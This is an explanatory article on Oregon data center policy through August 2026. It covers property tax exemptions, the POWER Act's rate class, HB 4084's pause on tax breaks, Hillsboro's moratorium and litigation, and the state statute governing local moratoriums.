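# Oregon Governor Tina Kotek's support for local data center pauses, August 2026

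## Oregon's data centers and the tax breaks that drew them

On 7 August 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek said she supported moratoriums on new data centers where cities and counties chose to adopt them. A data center is a building full of servers that store and process data, with its own power supply and cooling. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary, legally binding halt to accepting or approving new development of a given kind. A local moratorium applies only within the city or county that adopts it.

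Oregon has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the United States. Companies were attracted by cheap electricity, undersea cables, a mild climate and property tax exemptions. By 2026, the size of those exemptions and the industry's use of power and water had made data centers an issue in local and statewide elections.

### The industry and its owners

For tax purposes, Oregon defines a data center by its main business. Under the temporary rule in force when Albertine and Held (2026) wrote *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, a building's primary commercial purpose had to be storing, processing, transmitting or retrieving digital data. A manufacturer's own server room did not count, nor did a telephone or broadband switching center. Albertine and Held work for Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, and reproduced the rule for the seven-member panel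 that Kotek had convened in January 2026 to recommend state policy.

A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually run by a single company such as Amazon, Google or Meta for cloud computing or AI. Researchers' definitions vary. A Harvard-led team, which published its results in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, generally looked for several server-filled buildings of about 2,000 square meters each, with an average capacity of 40 megawatts. The team found 56 such facilities in Oregon between May 2024 and April 2025, second only to Virginia's 142, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026).

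Counts of all Oregon data centers, large and small, also vary. OPB (2026) put the total at roughly 125 in March. A presentation to the advisory committee, published by the State of Oregon (2026), used a figure of 123 from the website Data Center Map. The most thorough inventory is in *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, a September study by the Portland consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026). It counted 111 facilities in operation and 32 planned or under construction, 143 in total. The preliminary version in July counted 144.

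Much of the difference between the counts therefore comes from whether they include unfinished projects. The rest probably comes from how each directory treats small telecommunications sites and campuses with several buildings. OPB (2026) reported in August that Data Center Map lists 35 data centers in Hillsboro, a suburb west of Portland. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* (2026) reported 21 there, finished or under construction, on about 470 acres.

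The number of buildings is a weak measure of the industry, because a small exchange point and an Amazon campus can each count as one. Wirkkala and colleagues found that hyperscale facilities made up 67 of the state's 111 operating data centers and about 71% of the floor space. All 67 are in eastern Oregon, which they define as everything from The Dalles and Prineville eastward. Four counties (Washington, Morrow, Umatilla and Crook) hold more than 92% of the state's data center floor space.

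Amazon Web Services runs the campuses at Boardman in Morrow County and at Hermiston and Umatilla in Umatilla County. Apple and Meta are in Prineville, the seat of Crook County, and Google is in The Dalles, on the Columbia River in Wasco County. Hillsboro, in Washington County, instead has data centers owned by companies such as Digital Realty, STACK, QTS and NTT, and many of the buildings house several tenants. Similarly, 19 of the 32 facilities in the pipeline are "wholesale" data centers, whose owners lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants.

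### Why the companies came

Oregon's geography helped attract data centers. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) heard in February that operators valued the state's low-cost hydropower, its land and its landing points for fiber-optic cables from Asia. In OPB's *Amazon Expanding Data Centers In NE Oregon, Reaping Massive Tax Breaks*, Paul Chalmers, then head of assessment and taxation in Umatilla County, cited the northeast's inexpensive power first, then its available water and a climate that helps cool servers for much of the year.

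Oregon also has no sales tax, which matters to data centers because their equipment is expensive. *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers*, a presentation to the advisory committee by Wiser, a critic of the exemptions, estimated that Amazon had saved $3 billion from the lack of sales tax on $39.3 billion of investment in eastern Oregon. Forty other states give data centers partial relief from sales tax, so Oregon's advantage over them is smaller than that sum suggests.

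It is harder to establish how much the property tax exemptions helped attract data centers. When LinkedIn opened a data center in Hillsboro in 2016, it listed green energy, communications networks and mild temperatures ahead of tax exemptions among its reasons. *Troubling tax breaks for data centers* (MacKenzie, 2016) reports that the trade publication DatacenterDynamics doubted that order because taxes would be the site's biggest operating cost. LinkedIn had to promise only one job in return for five years of tax relief.

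Washington County's government says that large companies would be unlikely to choose the area without such agreements. Wiser agrees that the exemptions helped bring data centers to Oregon, but argues that they should have ended ten years ago, and notes that neither Washington State nor California exempts data centers from property tax. The two sides disagree about what companies would have done without the exemptions, which a company negotiating for one has good reason not to reveal.

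### How an exemption works

Oregon has two main tax break programs. One exempts qualifying business investments in areas called enterprise zones from tax for a limited period. The other, the Strategic Investment Program, dates from 1993 and exempts part of the value of very large projects.

Gorman (2026), in *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives*, described the enterprise zone procedure on behalf of the state's county assessors. One or more city, county, port or tribal governments draw the boundary of a zone and become its sponsor. A company applies to the sponsor before it starts construction, and the county assessor must approve the application. Each year the company files a claim, and the assessor checks its hiring and wages against the program's requirements. If the company falls short, the assessor must disqualify it and may add the tax it was exempted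 from in earlier years to its current bill.

The company's payments in the meantime depend on the type of zone. A standard three-year exemption covers all qualifying property and requires no payment in place of the tax. A two-year extension requires a payment for schools, and the sponsor can negotiate additional payments. The long-term rural exemption lasts from 7 to 15 years and also covers all qualifying property, with the same rules on school and additional payments. Elected or appointed local bodies can therefore grant very large tax breaks. In May 2023, the five commissioners of the Port of Morrow cast the last vote Amazon needed for exemptions worth an estimated $1 billion on five data centers, Fortune (2023) reported.

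A 2012 law makes the exemptions more valuable. It limits the taxable value of data centers in enterprise zones to their physical assets, excluding the company's brand or network, according to OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026).

A Strategic Investment Program deal takes more steps. The company applies to Business Oregon and negotiates terms with the local government. In Washington County, according to the county's *Strategic Investment Program Overview*, an independent firm analyzes the economic impact, the county holds a public hearing, and then a majority of the county commissioners and of any city council involved must vote in favor. The Oregon Business Development Commission, a state body, gives final approval. Gorman, however, told the committee that a county has no negotiating power where a city has jurisdiction.

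The agreement runs for up to 15 years. Under state law, the company pays ordinary property tax on the first $40 million to $150 million of value, depending on the size of the investment. It pays no property tax on the rest but owes a "community service fee" of 25% of the exempted tax, up to a cap. Local governments can ask for further payments.

Albertine and Held compared the programs as they stood for data centers in June 2026:

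| | Standard enterprise zone | Long-term rural enterprise zone | Strategic Investment Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length for a data center | 3 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Exemption | Full | Full | Partial |
| Data center exemptions in effect | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Data center taxes exempted in a year | $39.1 million | $233.6 million | $32 million, net of some local payments |
| Main counties | Washington, Multnomah | Crook, Morrow, Umatilla, Wasco | Morrow, Umatilla |
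| Open to new data centers | No, under a one-year bar in HB 4084, a 2026 law | Yes | Yes |

Google's newest data center in The Dalles shows how the Strategic Investment Program works. The figures come from *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*, an article on the local news site Columbia Community Connection. The project was worth about $1.2 billion, of which $100 million was taxable. The tax on that portion was $1.55 million, or 1.55%. At the same rate, the whole project would have owed $18.6 million, so the exemption saved Google about $17 million. The community service fee would have been a quarter of those savings, roughly $4.3 million, but the cap limited it to $2.5 million.

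Google also made a guaranteed annual payment of about $5.75 million, which Wasco County and the city share equally. It paid $9.8 million in total, a little more than half of the full bill, and saved about $8.8 million for the year. If the same property had qualified for a standard three-year enterprise zone exemption, Google would have owed neither property tax nor a substitute payment on it.

Data centers become fully taxable when their exemptions end, which supporters of both programs cite as a benefit, but that revenue is less certain than it looks. The state usually values a data center by subtracting depreciation from the owner's reported costs, so equipment that was new when the exemption began has lost much of its taxable value by the end. Gorman added that counties see more appeals to the Oregon Tax Court at that point, and that a county that did its own valuation must pay to defend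 it.

### The money

*The Oregonian* calculated that data centers would avoid about $450 million in property tax this year, according to *We've Been Very Foolish* (2026), from the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a think tank critical of the exemptions. Wiser attributed $360 million of that to The Dalles, Prineville, Umatilla and Morrow County and $90 million to Hillsboro, and estimated that $150 million of the total would otherwise have gone to schools across the state. Opponents rallied around the figure, and Brannan (2026), in *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement*, credited disclosures like it with building a coalition that has already defeated politicians.

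Business Oregon's figures in the table add up to only about $305 million. A difference in years probably explains part of the gap. The agency's total for standard enterprise zones, across all industries, was $68.3 million, which matches the $68 million that the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026) gave for the most recent completed tax year. Data centers' savings in those zones then rose from more than $45 million to $85 million, by *The Oregonian*'s count. County records also support a total well above $305 million. Gorman reported $123.6 million in exempted data center tax in Morrow County in 2025 and $119.7 million in Umatilla County. Those two counties total $243 million, not counting Hillsboro, Prineville or The Dalles.

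Data centers paid about $60 million in property tax, compared with the $450 million exempted. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, the preliminary slides that Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) showed the advisory committee on 31 July, gives $22.6 million for western Oregon and $37.6 million for the east. These figures understate the industry's contribution because they leave out negotiated payments and school fees. In Morrow and Umatilla counties, such payments came to about $38 million in 2025. Adding them brings the total to nearly $100 million, still less than a quarter of the tax exempted.

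The ECOnorthwest study is the broadest attempt so far to compare these sums with the industry's other effects. The Lemelson Foundation, a Portland nonprofit, paid for it. The researchers combined a commercial database of facilities with confidential employment records, county tax records and economic modeling, and they interviewed utilities, local governments and advocacy groups. They took no position on whether data centers are good for Oregon.

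ECOnorthwest found 2,630 people working directly in data center operations, 2,205 of them in eastern Oregon, according to OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026). Hyperscale data centers employ more than a tenth of the local workforce in Morrow County, while the industry accounts for 0.03% of jobs in western Oregon. Business Oregon's estimate of direct employment is much higher, at 7,600, perhaps partly because ECOnorthwest left out contractors, corporate staff and temporary construction workers. In its preliminary slides, which also counted the effects of suppliers and employees' spending, ECOnorthwest attributed about 10,400 jobs to data center operations and another 10,500 to recent construction.

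Relative to the tax breaks, the job numbers look weakest in Hillsboro. The eleven largest data centers owned by technology companies there each employ about 26 people on average and receive $7.6 million in tax relief, or roughly $294,000 per employee, according to *The Oregonian*'s analysis. The Bend Bulletin's *Oregon property tax breaks go largely to Big Tech* (2023) reported that a study the state commissioned in 2022 found that exemptions for data centers in general cost more than they returned in personal income tax. Income tax is a narrow measure for an industry with few workers, and it leaves out the payments that make up much of the return in a place like The Dalles.

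### Electricity

Data centers accounted for about 23% of Oregon's retail electricity sales in 2025. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimated that the centers used 14.0 terawatt-hours (14 billion kilowatt-hours) that year and would use 24.8 by 2030. They took each facility's installed computing power, adjusted it for the share in use, and added cooling and other overhead. The Harvard team separately estimated a comparable 11.1 terawatt-hours for the hyperscale facilities alone, over a slightly earlier period.

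The 2030 figure equals about 41% of all the electricity Oregon used in 2025. Data centers would take a smaller share of the 2030 total, about 35% if all other demand stayed flat, because their own growth would enlarge that total. The projection depends on planned facilities opening and finding power. *Oregon Data Centers* (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026), an analysis for the research firm S&P Global, reported that Hillsboro was running short of suitable land and renewable power and that some active projects had struggled to get enough electricity to operate at full size. There is a separate dispute over who pays for the new supply. The Legislature addressed it in 2025 with the POWER Act, which puts very large electricity users in their own rate class.

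### Host communities, water and air

In eastern Oregon, the benefits are easiest to see in local budgets and payrolls. ECOnorthwest's preliminary estimate is that data centers supplied about 32% of the property tax Morrow County collected, even though most of their value was exempt. Umatilla County received $14.2 million in negotiated and statutory payments in 2025, but that was only about 12 cents for each dollar of tax exempted. Chalmers told OPB that Amazon's oldest data centers there had started paying regular property tax as their exemptions expired.

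After years of hosting data centers, Prineville wants better terms. The city is home to Meta's largest operating campus in the United States, and *Prineville Wants More Out of Its Next Data Center Deal* (Franke, 2026) describes Meta employees eating lunch at a bar and grill that had opened six months earlier. But the Crook County school district, which serves Prineville, lost $10 million in local revenue to corporate property tax exemptions in 2019 and $29 million in 2024, as more data centers opened, according to Philomath News.

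The argument in The Dalles has been about water as well as taxes. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, and for years residents could not find out how much Google used. A lawsuit over the records eventually pushed the company to release its water use, according to *MCAT Data Center Issues and Actions* (2026), by the advocacy group Third Act. Opinion in the town remains split. In Columbia Community Connection, a local news outlet, local defenders of the Google agreements describe public revenue as healthy while some other Oregon counties are laying off staff. A column in the same outlet, *Tax Breaks, Water Use, School Cuts*, put the cost of hosting Google at $2,764 per student per year.

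Nobody can yet say how much water the industry uses statewide. ECOnorthwest found the records inconsistent, incomplete or missing. Its preliminary slides indicated that most data centers draw on municipal systems rather than directly on groundwater, and that two buildings of similar size can use very different amounts of water because of their cooling equipment. Air cooling needs little water on site but generally takes more electricity.

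Morrow County's water problem is more about quality than quantity. Nitrate, largely from farming and food processing, has contaminated groundwater in the Lower Umatilla Basin, where many households depend on private wells. Data centers did not create that pollution, but they can concentrate it, because evaporation removes water and leaves the nitrate behind. Senator Wyden's office (2026) raised this concern in a 2 July letter to the advisory committee and also acknowledged that data centers create good union jobs.

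The same basin holds the state's largest data centers and those that use the most power, along with many diesel backup generators. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon's air regulators had not modeled what would happen if all the generators ran during a long outage. OPB made its own estimate from pollution permits and concluded that the harm to public health, though uncertain, could be enormous.

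## The governor's approach before late July 2026

In late July 2026, Hillsboro became the first Oregon city to pause new data centers. Until then, Kotek had relied mainly on higher electricity rates for the industry and on an advisory committee for everything else. Early in the year, she signaled that she preferred to wait for the committee's recommendations before regulating (VanderHart, 2026, *As Oregon cities buck data centers*, OPB). She also promoted a bill that would have lengthened some of the industry's tax breaks, and agreed to exclude data centers only after members of her own party objected.

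### The POWER Act and electricity rates

The Oregon House gave the POWER Act its final vote on 5 June 2025 (Samayoa, 2025, *Oregon Legislature passes 'POWER Act,' targeting industrial energy users like data centers*), and Kotek signed it that year. The law applies to facilities that can use at least 20 megawatts and whose main business is computing infrastructure, data processing or web hosting. It requires the Oregon Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, to put these facilities in a separate rate class.

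Regulators divide a utility's costs among classes of customers and set each class's rates to recover its share. If a utility spreads the cost of new lines and power supplies over everyone, households can end up paying for growth they did not cause. A separate class lets regulators charge data centers for the costs their own demand creates. As a second protection, according to the *HB 3546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Reiley, 2025), large users must sign contracts of at least ten years with a minimum payment based on their projected use. A data center that asks for more power than it needs therefore still has to pay that minimum.

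At the start of 2026, households served by Portland General Electric (PGE), the state's largest utility, paid close to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, while large industrial users paid about 8 cents. The figures come from the Citizens' Utility Board, a ratepayer group, as reported by Samayoa (2026) in *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee*. The gap does not by itself prove a subsidy, because a utility spends less per kilowatt-hour to serve one large site than to serve thousands of homes.

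PGE was the first utility to apply the law. In May, the Oregon Public Utility Commission created a rate class called Schedule 96 for data centers served by PGE and set conditions for future contracts, according to its *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers*. PGE must have enough clean energy available before a large new customer can take service, and data centers must pay for grid equipment built for them even if they don't use it. Data centers with 100 megawatts or more of allocated capacity also pay a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which goes toward programs that reduce costs for households, including low-income ones.

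The new rates followed on 8 July. Data centers' rates rose by an average of 29%, while residential rates fell by 1.3%, commercial rates by 2.1% and other industrial rates by 1.4%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. Samayoa (2026), in *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*, put the data center increase at 29.7% and reported that the commissioners voted unanimously.

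Kotek called the July decision "a win for Oregonians" in the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Applauds PUC for Rate Increase on Data Centers*. It saved a typical household $1.91 a month. That saving may not last, because PGE was soon preparing to ask for a residential increase of nearly 4% in 2027, which would add roughly $6 a month, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026).

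The rates also covered only part of the state. The commission was still considering a new data center tariff for Pacific Power, another investor-owned utility, and the POWER Act does not apply to publicly owned or customer-owned utilities.

### The advisory committee

Kotek announced the Data Center Advisory Committee on 20 January 2026 and asked it for a report by October. The committee's goal was to help Oregon "take strategic advantage of the economic development opportunity created by new data centers" while keeping utility costs, infrastructure upgrades and environmental impacts sustainable, especially for low-income and working households.

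The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* set out five tasks. The committee was to recommend how the state could:

- encourage siting decisions that create jobs and raise long-term revenue for rural communities
- understand how data centers affect, and could help meet, Oregon's climate, clean energy and natural resource goals
- give data centers reliable energy without burdening ratepayers
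- protect limited water supplies, including those that farming depends on
- identify the issues that a policy framework for "responsible siting" would have to address

All five tasks concern how Oregon should develop data centers. None covers a temporary halt to construction, which the committee later declined to consider. A supporter of a pause could have cited the formal charge, in the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026), which mentions a need for siting criteria "before further development occurs". But the charge included no way to hold projects back while the committee worked.

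Kotek appointed seven members:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Margaret Hoffmann, co-chair | Oregon member of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body |
| Michael Jung, co-chair | Energy and climate policy professional |
| Dan Dorran | Chair of the Umatilla County commission |
| Greg Dotson | Associate professor at the University of Oregon |
| Bill Edmonds | Adjunct professor at the University of Portland |
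| Tim Miller | Director of the group Oregon Business for Climate |
| Jean Wilson | Operating partner at Sandbrook Capital |

Energy and climate experts are prominent on the list. Dorran was the only local elected official, and his county has several Amazon campuses. Nobody named in the announcement came from a data center company, a labor union or a ratepayer group, though the committee was to gather information from interested parties and take public comment. It was also to review other states' regulations and hold at least six monthly meetings, on subjects including energy, water, land use and economic development. The first meeting was on 27 February, when Kotek was already in a dispute over data centers at the Legislature.

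### HB 4084 and the tax break pause

The dispute concerned HB 4084, the main bill in a plan to make Oregon more attractive to business. Kotek had announced the plan in December 2025, the same week she announced her campaign for reelection. According to *HB 4084 C Staff Measure Summary* (McDonald, 2026), the bill created a fast track for state permits for up to 15 large projects at a time and put $40 million into a loan fund for industrial land. It also lengthened the tax exemptions available in standard enterprise zones.

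Zone sponsors could already add two years to the three-year exemption. The Oregon Legislature's *A-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026), dated 12 February, would have allowed longer extensions, with no fixed limit, for projects that met one of three tests. One test was substantial capital investment, and a data center costing hundreds of millions of dollars would probably have met it. Lawmakers later capped the extension.

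Critics wanted data centers excluded altogether. The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4084 A Staff Measure Summary* describes a proposed amendment that would have barred data centers and cryptocurrency mines from standard enterprise zones, long-term rural zones and the Strategic Investment Program, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

In late February, Kotek's office told reporters that it did not support an exclusion because the bill was meant to be broad and not aimed at any one industry. Kotek said, "My bill does not create more data centers," the Portland Tribune reported. Her statement did not address the complaint about cost. Data centers already received two-thirds of the tax relief in standard zones, so longer exemptions could have cost local governments a great deal even if companies built nothing extra. That same week, Kotek also said the growth of freestanding data centers in Oregon was "not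 sustainable", according to McCarty in *Oregon lawmakers advance one-year moratorium on tax breaks for data centers*.

Senator Jeff Golden, a Democrat from Ashland, planned to offer an exclusion in the budget subcommittee that he co-chaired. The bill then disappeared from that subcommittee's agenda and reappeared in another subcommittee, according to *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (VanderHart, 2026). Golden complained publicly about the move. Over the following weekend, Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Democrat from Eugene, proposed a compromise to pause new exemptions while the advisory committee did its work. The new subcommittee approved it on 2 March, and Kotek's office announced that she supported it, about a week after her initial refusal.

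Business groups and unions of construction and electrical workers opposed the pause because data centers provided work when many of their members had none. Alexandra Ring, a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities, raised a rural objection, telling lawmakers that the pause would fall hardest on places such as Prineville and Hermiston, which had used enterprise zones to attract jobs. Most of Oregon's enterprise zones are rural, so the pause did apply in rural areas, but data centers in eastern Oregon mostly relied on the long-term rural exemption, which the bill did not change.

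The final restrictions, in the Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026), bar new data center projects from winning approval for a standard exemption until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session adjourns. Supporters called this a one-year pause, but it took effect on 5 June 2026 and could last into fall 2027 or later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). Companies that already had approval kept their exemptions, even for unfinished buildings.

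A separate clause with no end date prevents zone sponsors from extending a data center's exemption beyond three years. Even if the Legislature lets the pause lapse, new data centers will qualify for shorter tax breaks than before. Olen (2026), in *Revenue Impact of Proposed Legislation*, estimated that this clause would bring local governments about $27 million a year from the 2030–31 tax year. Two years later, the longer exemptions for other industries would begin to cost local governments more than that, leaving them about $9 million a year worse off overall.

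The long-term rural exemption and the Strategic Investment Program both stayed open to new data centers. Together they accounted for about 87% of the data center taxes that Business Oregon listed as exempted. The pause covered the program that accounted for the other 13%, or closer to 19% using *The Oregonian*'s higher figures. According to Albertine and Held, sponsors had also approved 13 rural exemptions that companies had not yet begun to use, and ten of those were for data centers.

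Senator Janeen Sollman, a Hillsboro Democrat, cast the only vote against the bill in the full budget committee. In *Vote Explanation for HB 4084 C* (2026), she called the pause "a good start" but wrote that her constituents needed more certainty than a temporary measure could offer. Kotek signed the bill on 31 March (Bloomberg Tax, *Oregon Amends Jobs Creation Tax Credit Legislation*, 2026). Her office's later announcement, *Governor Kotek Signs Bills to Strengthen Oregon’s Economy and Create Jobs* (2026), promoted Oregon as "open for business" and did not mention the pause.

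### The rush before the deadline

In the three months between the subcommittee's vote and the start of the pause, Hillsboro received 17 applications for data center exemptions, according to OPB's *Hillsboro residents push back on 'data center explosion'* (2026). The city and Washington County approved them.

In late June, opponents sued both governments to cancel the approvals. *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) lists the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon, the state's largest teachers' union and Hillsboro city councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair among the plaintiffs. The applications, from companies including Adobe, Dropbox, NTT and QTS, appeared to cover updates to existing data centers and possible new ones at three sites, two of them farmland.

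The plaintiffs allege that officials rushed the approvals without proper public notice or city council oversight. They also object to the length of the tax breaks. In one case, they say, officials approved five five-year exemptions for NTT through a single application, so parts of its expansion would owe no property tax until 2051. Yet the state's standard enterprise zone program expires in 2032 unless lawmakers renew it, and Hillsboro's zone rules expire in 2027, Philomath News reported.

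The City of Hillsboro said state law required its staff to approve any application that met the standards. A city spokesperson added that the Legislature could have let local governments refuse applications in the months before the pause but had not. This is a serious answer to the charge of haste, and it places much of the responsibility on the drafting of HB 4084. It is a weaker defense of the exemptions' end dates, because the plaintiffs dispute whether staff had any authority to grant exemptions that outlast the program.

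### The May primary

While the applications were coming in, Myrna Muñoz, an educator and democratic socialist, defeated Sollman, the incumbent, in the Democratic primary of 19 May by 51.7% to 46.1%. No Democratic legislator in Oregon had lost to a primary challenger since 2018, according to VanderHart's *What does the primary’s biggest legislative upset say* (2026).

Muñoz built the campaign around data centers. One online ad, which appeared half a million times in five weeks, claimed that a data center poisons the land it stands on. Another featured the actor Jane Fonda. The campaign mainly targeted Sollman's unsuccessful bill to open farmland near Hillsboro to industry, initially 1,700 acres and later 373. Sollman protested that the bill ruled out stand-alone data centers. She also had a record of regulating the industry, having co-sponsored the POWER Act and voted against HB 4084. She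 told Willamette Week (*Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest*, 2026) that longtime supporters still asked her, "Why do you love data centers?"

Sollman mostly blamed her defeat on her vote against unemployment pay for striking public workers, which had angered the unions. The Service Employees International Union gave Muñoz about $150,000 and sent nearly 100 volunteers to knock on doors. The teachers' union, which disliked Sollman's ideas on school funding, gave more than $76,000. But VanderHart found that almost everyone agreed the backlash against data centers finally undid her. The unions had their own reasons to want Sollman out, and data centers gave them an argument that worked with voters.

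Another opponent of the tax breaks, Tammy Carpenter, won the Democratic nomination for a Washington County House seat. She had campaigned with Muñoz against them and later joined the Hillsboro lawsuit. Opposition extended beyond the left and the Portland suburbs. In La Pine, a small city in central Oregon, a bipartisan crowd protested against a planned 20-megawatt cryptocurrency data center, and the city council unanimously rejected it. Senator Mike McLane, a rural Republican who had opposed the tax break pause, said many of his constituents wanted to protect farmland and make data centers pay for their own infrastructure.

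Some of Kotek's allies and critics saw a political risk for the governor, who was up for reelection in November. Jody Wiser of Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group that had pressed for the exclusion in HB 4084, told Willamette Week that Kotek was vulnerable to a campaign like Muñoz's, but from the right. In June, when regulators briefly delayed PGE's proposed rate increase for data centers, Portland City Councilor Mitch Green suggested that a governor seeking reelection should be calling for a quick review.

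### "A cheap date"

Kotek discussed the rate increase at a press event on 2 July, five days before regulators approved it. She said Oregon had to "stop being a cheap date" for data centers, according to VanderHart's *Oregon governor says state is a ‘cheap date’ for data centers* (2026). She called for a comprehensive approach to water, energy and taxes, and asked whether local communities were getting the best possible deal when they granted tax breaks.

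Kotek's language was tougher than anything in the January announcement, but her policy had changed little. She gave no sign that she wanted to prohibit new data centers, a step politicians in some other states had proposed. When asked what should change, she said she would wait for the advisory committee, which she expected to produce "some very specific actions". Nora Apter of the advocacy group Climate Solutions, who appeared beside her, urged the governor and lawmakers to adopt a statewide strategy for "responsible data center growth" in the 2027 session.

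## What Oregon law allows cities, counties and the governor to do

An Oregon statute dating from 1980 lets cities, counties and special districts (local bodies that provide services such as water and sewers) temporarily halt development. They must first notify the state, hold a public hearing and justify the halt in writing. No comparable law lets the governor impose a moratorium. In the summer of 2026, the statute determined how quickly councils could act, which projects they could stop and how long a pause could last.

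Oregon's rules on moratoriums are in sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the *Oregon Revised Statutes*. Lawmakers moved several neighboring sections to another chapter in 2025 but left the main moratorium provisions where they were. In the opening findings, legislators declared that moratoriums can hurt property owners and the housing and economic plans of other local governments, but that moratoriums, especially short and narrow ones, "may be both necessary and desirable".

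### What counts as a moratorium

Under the current statute, a city or county that makes a practice of delaying or stopping building permits must formally adopt either a moratorium or a "public facilities strategy", a separate procedure for places where services cannot keep up with growth. The statute does not define "moratorium".

The requirement does not apply when a project conflicts with the existing plan or zoning. A city whose code already prohibits data centers can reject one, and some Oregon cities have such codes, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026).

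Many of the largest proposals would need a zoning or boundary change. State planners had inquiries about more than 9,000 acres of new data center development in April, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Facilitator Summary* (2026). About 6,500 of those acres would need new rural zoning or a larger urban growth boundary, the line around a city that limits urban development. Local governments can generally decline these changes, so they need a moratorium mainly for land where current zoning already allows data centers.

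An informal pause is legally weaker. Johnson and Huegel (2026), in *Data Center Potential Policy Options*, advised Clackamas County's commissioners that they could not tell staff to stop processing data center applications without first following the statute. Washington County's commissioners chose a resolution acknowledging public concern and what they called "a de facto moratorium", according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The county would still have to approve any application that met the existing criteria.

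### Notice, hearing and findings

A local government must give the Department of Land Conservation and Development, the state planning agency, written notice at least 45 days before the final public hearing on a moratorium. It must also write findings that justify the moratorium, and the hearing must cover those findings. The statute has no exception for emergencies.

The required findings depend on the reason for the moratorium. If the reason is a shortage of public facilities, the government must show how far new development would exceed their capacity. It must also limit the moratorium to the areas that would run short, and leave as much room as possible for housing and economic development when it allocates any remaining capacity. The government can use this reason only for urban land and land intended to become urban.

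Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) hears challenges to moratoriums. The cases on facility shortages summarized in LUBA's *Moratoria* concern water systems, sewers and roads. None concerns electricity, so a city worried mainly about the power grid would have little precedent for justifying a moratorium by a facility shortage.

For any other reason, the government must show a "compelling need". On urban land, that takes at least five findings:

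- existing rules and other laws cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the area
- the moratorium will not unreasonably restrict the supply of needed housing or of commercial and industrial buildings
- other ways of achieving the same goal are unsatisfactory
- the harm from not acting outweighs the effects on other local governments, including development that moves to them
- the government has the resources to finish new rules while the moratorium is in effect

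On rural land, the government does not have to weigh the effects on its neighbors, but it must have a work plan and a schedule. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee heard in April that about a fifth of the state's data centers are on rural industrial land.

LUBA has called the compelling need test stringent. In *Davis v. City of Bandon* (1990), it ruled the city's findings insufficient because they did not explain why housing built under the existing rules would necessarily cause irrevocable harm. But it accepted that a city could show such harm if it would lose a site unusually well suited to a planned public park. A city running out of industrial land, such as Hillsboro, could argue by analogy that a data center would use up a site it cannot replace.

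*Kovash v. Columbia County* (2015) is a greater obstacle to a pause intended to last until the Legislature acts. Columbia County said zoning rules could address the harms it had identified, but it wanted to avoid amending its zoning twice. LUBA ruled that administrative convenience did not justify a moratorium. In Clackamas County, Johnson and Huegel similarly warned that new state laws in 2027 could override local zoning changes and force staff to repeat their work. That is a sensible reason to postpone rezoning, but *Kovash* suggests it would not justify a moratorium.

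Hillsboro's findings may also be open to challenge. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026), the city found "enough potential questions and concerns" to justify further study but did not conclude that data centers harm its environment or economy. It is unclear whether that would satisfy a statute that requires existing rules to be inadequate to prevent irrevocable harm.

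The city has two good replies. First, the statute requires only "reasonably available information", and LUBA has held that a local government doesn't have to produce evidence that would be unreasonably difficult or expensive to gather. Second, the moratorium is fairly narrow. It covers data centers and battery storage facilities only as a site's "primary use", according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). A use is primary if it accounts for more than 20% of the floor area or construction value, or more than 20% or 20 megawatts of the electrical capacity, so a factory with a modest server room can still apply.

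### Time limits and extensions

The time limits depend on the ground for the moratorium and, for compelling need, on whether the land is urban or rural:

| | Shortage of public facilities | Compelling need, urban land | Compelling need, rural land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial limit | Six months from adoption of a correction program | 120 days | None stated |
| Longest single extension | Six months | Six months | None stated |
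| Number of extensions | Three at most | No stated limit | None stated |

A correction program is a plan to fix the shortage, and the government has 60 days from the start of the moratorium to adopt one. A moratorium based on a shortage can therefore last about 26 months. Johnson and Huegel told Clackamas County that any moratorium would require a correction program, but the statute requires one only when the moratorium is based on a shortage of facilities. They also gave the 120-day limit without distinguishing urban from rural land.

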